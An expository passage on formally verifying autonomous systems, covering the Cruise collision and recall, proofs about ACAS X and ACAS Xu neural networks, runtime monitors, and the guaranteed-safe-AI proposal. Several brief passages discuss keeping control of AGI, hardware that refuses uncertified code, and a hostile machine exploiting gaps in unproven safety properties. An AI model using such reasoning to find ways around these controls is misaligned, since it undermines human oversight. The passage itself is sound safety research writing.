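A model checker could test these requirements against every combination of percepts on its list, without an accurate model of the street. Gathering evidence would then be one of the choices that Fisher, Dennis and Webster propose to verify. The proof would still not guarantee that the evidence was good, since an operator could look and miss someone.

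Waiting also has a cost. A car that has stopped on a railway crossing, for example, may need to move before anyone can look underneath it. Let p be the probability that someone is under the car or touching it, H the harm that moving would then cause, and C the expected harm from waiting for a look. Moving at once has an expected harm of pH. If the look reliably finds anyone who is there, waiting is better when

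pH > C

If H is 1,000 times C, the car should wait whenever the probability is above 1 in 1,000. The probability is surely much higher than that after an unexplained impact close to where another car has just hit a pedestrian. If a train is approaching, C may be large enough that the car should move, so the first requirement needs an exception for such cases.

Cruise's rule could not make this comparison. The software detected the woman inconsistently just before the impact, but it still concluded that it was a side impact and chose its response accordingly. If a system has only yes-or-no beliefs, engineers can add another, such as "location of impact uncertain". They can also make the comparison in advance and write the result into a fixed rule, as in the three requirements. They still have to decide which events should prompt the system to check. A collision is an obvious choice, but in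 Tempe the trigger would have had to be subtler, such as the software repeatedly changing its classification.

### The suspension and the recall

California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), dated 24 October, suspended Cruise's permit to carry the public. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles also suspended the company's driverless testing permit, as announced in California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). The order gave two reasons: the pullover showed that Cruise's cars might not respond safely when a pedestrian was involved, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the department, the video that Cruise showed its officials ended at the first stop, and nobody told them that the taxi had moved again. Quinn Emanuel, which did not interview the regulators, concluded that Cruise had played or tried to play the full video over a poor internet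 connection but had failed to point out the dragging. This failure is serious for a regulator, but it doesn't affect whether the software made the right choice.

Cruise then recalled the software in 950 vehicles. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), Cruise stated that it had updated the "Collision Detection Subsystem" and that the taxi would have remained stationary with the update. This component detects a collision and chooses the response, and Cruise did not specify which function it had changed. It may have corrected the belief, so that the software would recognise the impact as frontal. It may instead have changed the rule, so that the car stays put after any collision with a possible person, or changed both.

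These changes would have the same effect in a replay of this accident, but might not in the next one. A stricter rule would help even when the software gets the location of the impact wrong, but better detection would not. In its description of the defect, Cruise said that the software mistook the impact for a side collision. This suggests that Cruise changed the detection rather than the rule, but doesn't establish it. Cruise didn't mention the map error in that description.

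Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that the old software could have led to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles in total before the accident. If such collisions happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in five million miles is about 39 per cent at the higher rate and 5 per cent at the lower. The accident therefore fits the higher rate better, although a single event is weak evidence.

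The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, had opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. It identified five collisions with pedestrians, three of which caused injuries. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) closed the investigation, citing the recall and the end of Cruise's operations. By then no version of the software was running on public roads, so no driving record will show how well the update worked.

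## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving outcomes inside a stated model

A rival approach to verification includes the physical surroundings in the theorem, whereas a proof about the rule that Cruise's taxi followed would have left out the street where the woman lay. Researchers taking this approach describe vehicles' motion with differential equations, state the conditions under which the description holds, and prove that no motion it allows ends in a collision. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and their colleagues tried this on a collision avoidance system intended for all large aircraft.

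After a series of mid-air collisions, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided in the 1970s to develop TCAS, a device that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It is now compulsory on large airliners. The FAA later began work on a family of successors called ACAS X. Like TCAS, the version for airliners gives only vertical advice, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, tells them to turn left or right.

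The designers of TCAS worked out its rules from the geometry of flight paths, but the designers of ACAS X had a computer optimise the advice. They described an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to possible next states with given probabilities. They assigned a large penalty to a near collision and a small one to alerting the pilot. The computer calculated a score for each piece of advice at every point of a very large grid of situations. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between the nearest grid points and generally gives the advice with the best score. A reviewer cannot check this table of scores by reading through rules, because nobody wrote it by hand.

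### The safe region

The FAA defines a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) asked in which situations following a given piece of advice prevents a near collision at every later moment. These situations form the safe region of that advice. They did not try to prove that ACAS X always prevents near collisions, because no advice can do so when two aircraft are already too close.

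The region depends on assumptions about how the two aircraft fly and what data the system has. The other aircraft, called the intruder, keeps a constant speed and direction, and the pilot's own aircraft changes only its vertical speed. The pilot starts to comply within a set time, up to five seconds for a first advisory, and then accelerates vertically at a quarter of gravity or more until the aircraft reaches the advised vertical speed. The system has the exact position and speed of both aircraft.

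Suppose the advice is to climb and the pilot reacts at once. Let v be the climb rate at the start, u the advised rate and a the minimum acceleration. After t seconds the aircraft has climbed at least

vt + at²/2

until it reaches the rate u, and from then on at least

ut − (u − v)²/2a

An intruder flying level is in the safe region if, at every moment, it is either more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet below this minimum height. A pilot who climbs harder than necessary widens the vertical gap.

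For example, suppose two aircraft are in level flight at the same height, closing at 800 feet per second (about 470 knots). One is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) and accelerates to that rate at a quarter of gravity (about 8 feet per second squared). It gains 100 feet in about 5.6 seconds, while the two aircraft come about 4,400 feet closer. The advice is therefore safe if they start more than about 4,900 feet apart. If the pilot instead takes three seconds to react, and the aircraft accelerates downward during that delay at a third of gravity, the worst case Jeannin and colleagues allow, it takes about 17 seconds to get 100 feet above its starting height. The required distance then grows to about 14,000 feet.

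*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates the safety theorem in a compact form. Slightly simplified, it is

(init ∧ L) → [(advise; fly)\*] no near collision

"Init" stands for simple starting conditions, and L means that the situation is in the safe region of the current advice. The star means any number of repetitions, and the brackets mean that the statement after them is true at the end of every possible run. In each repetition, the system either keeps its old advice or chooses new advice that satisfies L, and the aircraft then move in any way the equations permit. The theorem has the form "if φ, then ψ", but ψ now describes the aircraft rather than a program's memory.

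Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues proved the theorem in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016) with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. Speeds, delays and accelerations remain symbols in the proof, so it covers infinitely many encounters and still applies if the FAA changes the numbers. The proof took hundreds of hours of human work, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which presents a way to generate a formula for the safe region automatically.

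### Checking 648 billion table entries

The theorem describes an ideal adviser that never gives advice outside its safe region. To check whether the real table does the same, Jeannin and colleagues needed a test that a computer could run quickly, but the definition of the region refers to every future moment. They derived a formula that doesn't involve time and proved it equivalent to the definition. They then checked the advice at all 648,591,384,375 grid points, which took about eight days on a cluster of ten machines.

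With a three-second delay, 97.7 per cent of the points passed, either because the advice was safe or because no available advice would have been. At the other 2.3 per cent, about 15 billion points that Jeannin and colleagues call counterexamples, the table gave advice outside its safe region although a safe alternative existed. The percentages don't measure the risk of flying with ACAS X, because some grid points describe common encounters and others very rare ones. They also depend on which points the researchers count. The 2016 article limits this check to the 196 billion points where the system's previous output was "clear of conflict", meaning no action is needed. It again reports about 15 billion counterexamples, nearly 8 per cent of the smaller total.

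In one counterexample, the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute while an intruder 1,200 feet above it descends at the same rate. They are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second. If neither aircraft maneuvers, they pass each other's height after 12 seconds, while still far apart horizontally, and are never in danger. But the table's advice is "do not climb". If the pilot obeys, the aircraft levels off after gaining about 155 feet. The intruder keeps descending and passes it 22 seconds after the advice, with only 67 feet of vertical separation.

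Jeannin and colleagues traced this fault largely to the table's inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and the ACAS X developers began improving the estimate. Simulations can also find such faults. The 2016 article describes a very similar case that the developers had found independently in simulations.

Many counterexamples are harmless, because ACAS X often waits before disturbing the pilot and strengthens its advice later. Jeannin and colleagues therefore defined a weaker condition, "safeable", for advice that the system can still correct later. This reduced the number of counterexamples from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. In one remaining case, two aircraft are descending 1,500 feet apart and closing slowly, and the table's advice is to maintain the descent. By the time the pilot could respond to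 a correction, neither a climb nor a steeper descent would prevent a near collision. An immediate instruction to climb would prevent it.

Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification. They had not checked situations between grid points, where interpolation can select advice that is not the best at any of the surrounding points. They also left out the corrections ACAS X makes in flight for nearby ground, other equipped aircraft and several intruders at once. So they proved that advice within the safe regions prevents near collisions in their model, but not that the actual system always gives such advice.

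The theorem also assumes that pilots comply with the system's advice. Jeannin and colleagues mention the 2002 collision over Überlingen, which happened after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting advice. If a pilot follows the controller instead of the system, the theorem no longer guarantees anything. The assumption that the intruder flies straight is also strong, although most aircraft do so most of the time. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022) relaxed it in *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* by treating the encounter as a game in which the intruder makes its own choices.

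### Forty-five small networks

ACAS Xu's table occupied more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft electronics. As an experiment, its developers replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network handles one combination of the previous advice and the time left until the aircraft reach the same height. It takes the distance between the aircraft, two angles and two speeds as inputs, and scores five possible outputs: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

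*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for proving properties of such networks. Each network has 300 hidden nodes. A node adds up weighted values from the previous layer and applies the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we knew which nodes were passing their sums on, the network would reduce to linear equations. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, could then determine whether any input in a given range produces a forbidden output.

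A network with two nodes is small enough to check by hand. In one such network, the first node calculates max(0, x), the second calculates max(0, −x), and the output is the first value minus the second. The specification is that inputs from 0 to 1 never produce an output above 1. As in model checking, we look for a violation. For every input in this range, the first node gives x and the second gives 0, so the output is x, which is at most 1. There is no violation, so the specification holds for all the infinitely many inputs from 0 to 1.

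A network with 300 nodes has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of passing and blocked nodes, far too many to try. Reluplex first allows node values that violate the ReLU rule, then repairs them one node at a time. It splits a node into its two cases only after several repairs have failed. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about a tenth of the nodes often settled all the others.

They tested ten properties. The table lists seven of them, and Reluplex proved the remaining three, each for a single network.

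| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit (low scores are better) | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the output is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved |
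| If the intruder is directly ahead but slower and flying the same way, the output is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the output is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| If the vertical separation is large, the output is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| If the vertical separation is large and the previous advice was "weak left", the output is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

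The first property alone took about 110 hours of computing. Katz and colleagues explain that the 35 violations of the second were acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. The last property in the table revealed a real discrepancy between a network and the original table, which the developers planned to correct by retraining. The proofs also rely on rounded arithmetic. Reluplex checks for accumulated errors, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee correct results.

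### Correct outputs that lead to a collision

Each of these properties is about a single output. In flight, an output changes the aircraft's course, which changes the next input. When a system and its surroundings affect each other this way, engineers call the two together a closed loop.

A component can meet its specification while the whole system is unsafe. Suppose the specification requires a turn whenever an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. A network commands a strong left turn for one second, then a strong right turn for one second, and keeps alternating. Every output is a turn, so the network meets the specification, but the aircraft's heading only swings three degrees to the left and back, and it flies almost straight into the intruder.

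*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analyses the 45 networks in closed loop. It assumes perfect sensors, instant compliance with the networks' advisories, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. A safe system should at least succeed in these conditions, which are easier than those real aircraft face.

They rounded each situation to a point on a grid before running a network on it, so the number of possible inputs was finite. They then divided the near collisions into 1,267,200 groups and worked backwards from each one. They calculated which situations one second earlier would have led there under the networks' own commands, and repeated this second by second. The rounded system is safe if no such chain reaches back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active. A chain that does reach that far is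 a route from a normal start to a near collision.

The search usually found a route within a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the routes on the original networks without rounding, and some again ended in near collisions. In one case, the aircraft is already moving away from the path of an intruder behind it, and the networks turn it back into that path. In another, the command changes from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near collision. At that moment, the angle to the intruder passes from −180 to 180 degrees. The direction is the same, but the network's input changes sharply. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

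Simulation would have found few of these cases. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 near collisions per batch of 1.5 million random encounters at equal height, and 0.07 per batch when the height difference was changing. For a narrower range of conditions, they proved that a version of the system that rounds its inputs is safe if the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The same version is not safe at 950 to 1,000 feet per second. The proof does not cover the system without rounding, and all these results concern an early prototype.

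In these encounters, the near collisions happened even though the system's information was exact and the aircraft carried out every command, so the fault lay in the system's choices. Fisher, Dennis and Webster's rule about harmful intentions would not catch this fault, because these networks store no belief about where a turn will lead. To judge the networks' choices, engineers need a specification that covers a whole sequence of turns, and therefore a model of how the aircraft moves.

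Proofs about components can still contribute if engineers choose the right properties. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a program that takes the whole system's requirement P and calculates the weakest condition A on a network's outputs that guarantees P. If engineers can prove that the network always satisfies A, the whole system satisfies P. If the network is too complex for such a proof, they can check A while the system is running.

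### The size of the problem in 2025 and 2026

Each ACAS Xu network has only about 13,000 weights. Researchers have since built many other tools and compare them in VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020 and whose seventh round was scheduled for Lisbon in 2026. Eight teams took part in 2025, with 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones. VNN-COMP concentrates on properties of single outputs. In a separate 2025 competition for closed loops, five tools worked on 12 benchmarks. Researchers are also extending the older methods. For example, *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) presents a framework for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

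The number of inputs can be an obstacle as well as the number of weights. Bak and Tran's method only has to run the network, so it can handle any number of weights, but it needs a small number of inputs. If each of five inputs can take 100 values, there are 10 billion combinations. A small image of 1,000 pixels, each black or white, has about 10³⁰¹ combinations. A language model has billions of weights and accepts long texts, and nobody has a numerical formula for most of what people want from its answers.

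### Comparing the world with the model

Even a complete proof about a closed loop applies only while the real surroundings match the model. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) addresses this problem with a runtime monitor. Unlike a proof made beforehand, the monitor can provide evidence that the theorem applies to the current situation.

The method has four steps, which a braking car can illustrate:

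1. Engineers prove offline that every motion the model allows is safe. Here the model assumes that the brakes slow the car by b metres per second squared, and the theorem is that the car stops before an obstacle if it starts braking early enough.
2. A theorem prover derives a formula that compares two successive measurements and is true only if the model allows the change from one to the other. If the speed falls from v to w, the model requires the car to have travelled (v² − w²)/2b metres. The prover also derives limits on how long the change may take.
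3. During the drive, the monitor inserts the measured values into the formula. One part of it, the controller monitor, checks each command before the car carries it out. Another, the model monitor, checks whether the car then moved as the model allows.
4. If a check fails, a simple fallback, such as full braking, takes over.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applies the method to rules for driverless cars. It states that if the earlier situation met the theorem's conditions and the monitor confirms that the model allows the change, the new situation is safe too. The proof therefore applies to both measured states of the real car.

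The controller monitor also allows the use of an unverified component. A neural network can propose any command, and the monitor lets through only those that the proof permits. The monitor resembles the filter that Jilk called a deontological governor, except that its rules come from a proven model of motion. Jeannin and colleagues suggested the same arrangement for ACAS X, with a check that would replace advice outside the safe regions.

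In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the proof down to the program that runs on the machine and tried the result on ordinary robots. The remaining assumption is that the physical surroundings behave as the model describes, which the monitors check during operation.

### Braking on ice

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and its designers assume that it can always brake at 6 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is v²/2b = 400/12, or about 33 metres. The car keeps just over this distance from the nearest obstacle and satisfies every condition of the theorem. But the road is icy, so the car actually brakes at only 2 metres per second squared and needs 400/4 = 100 metres to stop.

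| Seconds after braking starts | Speed in the model (m/s) | Speed on ice (m/s) | Distance travelled on ice (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 2.0 |
| 1.0 | 14.0 | 18.0 | 19.0 |
| 1.8 | 9.2 | 16.4 | 32.8 |

The monitor works correctly. After a tenth of a second, the car has slowed from 20 to 19.8 metres per second. According to the formula, it should have travelled (400 − 392)/12, or about 0.7 metres, while slowing by that much, but it has travelled 2 metres, so the monitor reports a violation. By then the car is about 31 metres from the obstacle and needs 98 metres to stop. It hits the obstacle at roughly 16 metres per second, nearly 60 km/h.

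*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) proves that the monitor detects such departures as early as possible, and early enough for the fallback to recover "in the model". This guarantee of recovery does not extend to ice, where the fallback is full braking and full braking does not work as the model assumes.

The monitor could not have raised the alarm before the car braked, because the assumption concerns a braking limit that the car had not yet approached. Gentle braking at 1 metre per second squared works equally well on dry tarmac and on this ice, so the measurements fit the model until the car needs more than 2 metres per second squared. To find out sooner, the car would have to brake hard for a moment while it still had more than 100 metres of clear road. This may be reasonable once on an empty road in winter, but not every few seconds with traffic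 behind. The designers could instead assume 2 metres per second squared at all times and keep 100 metres clear, but traffic would then have to be much slower or sparser. They could also lower the assumed value whenever a thermometer shows frost, but the car's safety would then depend on air temperature reliably indicating whether there is ice.

The timing of a violation therefore matters as much as its detection. *Agents as Software* (2026), which is about programs built on language models, distinguishes violations that a monitor can still correct from those that "cross a point of no return". A program that has relied on old data can fetch new data, but the car on ice passed that point before there was anything for the monitor to detect.

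### Monitors for agents with beliefs

Fisher and Dennis's group adopted a similar idea for programs with beliefs and intentions. Trying every combination of perceptions makes the model checker slow, but if engineers leave some out, the proof may not cover what the program perceives in use. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues therefore use the same description of the environment for the proof and for a runtime monitor, which checks the program's actual perceptions against it (*Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, 2018).

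They write the description as a trace expression, a formula that specifies which sequences of events can occur. For example, suppose a cruise control has four possible perceptions, including that the driver is braking and that the driver is accelerating. If the engineers assume that nobody does both at once, only 12 of the 16 combinations remain, and the checker has less to search. If a faulty pedal sensor later reports both, the monitor detects that the proof no longer covers the situation. *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (2018), a longer account of the work, proposes that the system should then reassess whether it is still safe. Ferrando and colleagues demonstrated the method on two cruise-control programs.

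This monitor compares the sequence of perceptions with the expected sequences, and cannot determine whether a perception is true. When the rescue robot's sensor misses the survivor under the rubble, the robot receives two readings of "nobody here". That sequence is normal, so the monitor detects no error.

### What a monitor can miss

A check on motion might have helped in Tempe. Uber's software repeatedly predicted that Elaine Herzberg would stay where she was, but she kept walking. A monitor that compared each predicted position with the next measured one could have reported the mismatch several seconds before the impact, while the car still had room to stop, and it would not have needed a category for jaywalkers. It would have needed a tolerance for measurement errors, and a narrow tolerance would have produced the false alarms that Uber's engineers feared. It would also have needed a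 fallback, such as slowing down whenever an object did not move as predicted.

All such checks can use only what sensors measure. The 2018 extension of ModelPlex allows for measurement uncertainty within known limits, but if no sensor detects an object, there is no measurement to compare.

A monitor can also miss things that the sensors do detect. Jeannin and colleagues' model contains only two aircraft. Suppose a third approaches from behind while the first two fly as the equations predict. A monitor derived from that model would report no violation, even if the recommended climb led into the third aircraft. Engineers can add a check that no other aircraft is nearby, but only if they think of it. Some researchers therefore propose including far more of the world in the model.

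## Guaranteed safe AI: the proposal to build a good enough model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building models that contain every effect relevant to safety. Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, two of its seventeen co-authors, had suggested in 2016 verifying that a system acts correctly given what it knows, which avoids modelling its surroundings. The 2024 paper instead seeks guarantees about what a system does to the world.

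### Three parts and their levels

A "guaranteed safe" AI system comes with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is an environment model that describes mathematically how the system affects the outside world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The result still has the form "if φ, then ψ", where φ is the world model and ψ is the safety specification.

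Without a world model, engineers can restrict only a system's outputs, such as a chatbot's words, but not their effects on readers. Jilk had made the same point about the rule "never kill a human". Dalrymple and colleagues briefly consider an alternative close to Fisher's, requiring that a chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. They object that nobody can reliably extract beliefs from an opaque neural network.

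They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | AI-generated causal models, tested against human-made ones | Plain language, interpreted by an opaque AI | Standard tests |
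| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few easily stated properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logic, with neural networks recognising some human concepts | Automated search for failures, using only inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts that humans have audited | Automated search that also uses internal states |
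| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | | | A search whose coverage is known after a finite time |
| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

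Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. The highest level for world models uses no world model, because a specification that holds in every possible world depends on no assumption that could be false. Fisher and Dennis's formulas about a program's memory come close to this level, but such a specification cannot guarantee that nobody gets hurt. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore expect engineers to mix levels within one system, such as level 5 for its sensors and a lower level for its interactions with people.

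Under the guaranteed safe AI proposal, a driverless car could have two specifications. A full rulebook applies in situations the world model covers. In other situations, a backup system follows a smaller set of core rules, using a model with weaker assumptions. Runtime monitors determine which specification applies. This design allows for situations the main model omits, but the core rules still need assumptions of their own.

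### Models that include their own uncertainty

Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to represent both Bayesian uncertainty, where the modellers can assign probabilities to the possibilities, and Knightian uncertainty, where they can't.

Suppose a warehouse robot wants to drive down an aisle, and the specification limits the chance of hitting someone to 10 in 1,000. In one model, staff rarely cross the aisle, and the chance of a collision is 1 in 1,000. In another, they cross often, and the chance is 50 in 1,000. If the evidence gives the first model a probability of 90 per cent, the overall chance is

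0.9 × 1/1,000 + 0.1 × 50/1,000 = 5.9/1,000

The robot is allowed to drive. If nobody can say which model is more likely, the verifier has to use the more pessimistic one, and the robot must wait. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how allowing for ignorance makes a system more cautious. Neither calculation helps if the real danger is a collapsing shelf that both models omit. The model that engineers use for the proof then has the same fault that Rakow identified in sets of possible beliefs.

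People are especially hard to predict, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling each person as a set of possible behaviours and having the verifier check them all. For models learned from data, they favour Bayesian inference over many competing theories, so that the system remains uncertain where the theories disagree. They acknowledge exact inference usually takes too much computing, and hope neural networks can approximate it.

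They also explain how doubt about the model weakens a proof. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, and engineers prove that the system meets its specification in the model for n steps. The specification then holds in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million and each step lasts one second, the formula gives a guarantee of 99.6 per cent for an hour (3,600 steps) and practically zero for a year (about 31.5 million steps). Over a year, then, the proof no longer rules out harm, though harm is not necessarily likely, since most errors in a model are harmless. A 99 per cent guarantee for a year would require an ε of about one in 3 billion.

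Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying some systems for a limited period and verifying them again before each renewal. This makes each proof easier, but multiplying 8,760 one-hour guarantees gives the same figure as one guarantee for a year. Renewals improve the guarantee only if engineers use what they have observed to reduce ε, which the verifier cannot calculate from the model.

### The claim that only proof will do

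Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further in *Provably safe systems*, arguing that proof is the only way to guarantee that people will keep control of artificial general intelligence. They reason that no machine, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible.

Their plan is to let AI systems discover useful knowledge and methods, then translate these into ordinary programs that come with proofs that they are safe. The deployed programs would generally not be neural networks, whose workings seem too messy to verify. Secure hardware would operate only with a valid proof, so a graphics processor would not run uncertified code and a drone would not fly without a proof of safety. AI could write the programs and proofs, but people would keep control of the specifications, with AI assistance.

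Tegmark and Omohundro argue that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable AGI. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that any statement true in all models of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful hostile machine may find it.

The argument works for a finite computer with a complete description, but not for a computer together with its surroundings. In Gödel's theorem, a "model" is any mathematical structure that fits the axioms. If the axioms include too little biology to prove a drug safe, the theorem implies only that the drug does harm in some structure that fits them, and the drug may still be safe for real people. Conversely, a proof rules out only the attacks that the axioms cover. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark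 and Omohundro, mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the verification had not modeled.

The two papers' answer is to extend the proofs down to the hardware and, in the most ambitious version, to derive the world model from the laws of physics. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), argues that such a proof may lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. But present physics is extremely accurate in ordinary conditions, and Dalrymple and colleagues would add to the specification that the system must stay within those conditions. They concede a stronger objection in a footnote, which is that even perfect physics would not tell anyone whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells that people have to learn by observation.

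### Variables that nobody can list

Seshia, another signatory, had described a more basic difficulty eight years earlier in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written with Sadigh and Sastry. The paper gives the example of a driverless car in rush-hour traffic, where it may be impossible even to define all the variables that a model of the car's surroundings should contain, let alone all the ways they might change.

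In older applications of verification, such as the programs that connect a computer to a printer, engineers can assume that the surroundings might do almost anything. Seshia and colleagues warn that for a car, such a broad assumption would probably produce so many false errors that verification would be useless. For example, if the model lets pedestrians leap into the road at any moment and at any speed, the checker will find a collision for every car that moves. Engineers therefore have to exclude some behaviour from the model, even though somebody may behave that way on a real road.

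Dalrymple and colleagues, who ask for a world model that over-approximates all relevant effects "if feasible", face the same choice when they give each person a set of possible behaviours. The verifier will approve very little if the set is wide, but narrowing it makes the guarantee depend on people staying within it.

Seshia and colleagues propose finding assumptions that are sufficient to guarantee the specification and that the car can monitor as it drives, ideally the weakest such assumptions, rather than trying to list everything. They also recommend specifying what the whole system must do instead of what each part must do. For example, it is easy to require that a moving car keep a minimum distance from every object, whereas nobody can write an exact definition of a pedestrian for a camera system to apply. The distance rule covers a person pushing a bicycle without needing a category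 for them, but it depends on sensors that detect every object and on assumptions about how objects move. Those assumptions may fail when it is too late to stop.

### Estimates and guarantees

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, disputes that any such model could support strong guarantees about the physical world. The essay's first example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a verification tool on the landing software, but their guarantee covered faults in the program, not whether the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On these figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50 to about 40 per cent.

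Dickson then considers what it would take to include a human body in the model. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell, with 2 billion atoms, for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, and a new virus may take years to cause harm. The simulation would also need a starting state, and Google scientists spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain. That map took up 1.4 petabytes of data.

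Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model, and they give three replies. They argue first that the model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee will be only as strong as the knowledge behind it. Second, an AI system able to take control from people would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, which would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. Third, they argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

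The second reply is the weakest. A machine planning an attack only has to predict the effects of one plan that works, but a verifier needs a model that is right about every plan the machine might choose. The third reply is correct, and it applies to testing as much as to proof. But an explicit assumption can still be false, so this reply doesn't show that the guarantees will be strong.

Much of the remaining disagreement is over the word "guarantee". Dickson takes it to mean proof that a failure will never happen, and says that engineers who model bridges or drones obtain estimates instead. Tegmark and Omohundro do promise proof. Dalrymple and colleagues define the term more loosely and accept an upper limit on the probability of harm, or even an estimate of that limit. They note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later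 cut the rate to below 0.4 per cent. This is a good argument for models, but the lower failure rate was still measured rather than proved.

### A DNA synthesiser that refuses dangerous orders

Both sides discuss a machine that makes DNA to order and must not make anything dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues describe two such machines. The first, which they list among the easy early targets, provably cannot make certain pathogens. The second judges whether the risk from any given sequence stays below a set limit.

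The first kind is simple enough to prove safe by hand. DNA can be written as a string of the letters A, C, G and T. Suppose the list of forbidden fragments contains only GTTG, and a customer orders ACGTTGCA. The program compares each run of four letters with the list. ACGT and CGTT are not on it, but GTTG is, so the program rejects the order. Because the program stops at the first match and starts synthesis only after comparing the last run, synthesis can start only if no run matched. This holds for orders of every length, and the proof requires no biology. Real fragments are longer, but the reasoning is the same.

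The proof supports only part of what the public wants to know.

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The program never approves an order that contains a listed fragment | Proof |
| The machine runs this program, and nobody has altered it or the list | Inspection, tamper sensors, and proofs about the hardware under physical assumptions |
| The machine makes the sequence that the program approved | Tests of the chemistry |
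| Every dangerous sequence contains a listed fragment | Biological knowledge |

The second kind of machine would need its world model for the last claim, and that model has to relate molecular structure to disease. A fragment of 50 letters has 150 variants that differ in one letter and 11,025 that differ in two. Engineers can add all of these variants to the list, but only biologists can find out which are dangerous. The list also can't include harmful sequences that are unlike anything known.

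Engineers could reverse the rule and let the machine make only sequences that biologists have found harmless. This would over-approximate the danger and protect people from unknown sequences. But Dalrymple and colleagues also want the machine to accept sequences that could benefit health, many of which will be new. Even the list of harmless sequences would depend on experiments.

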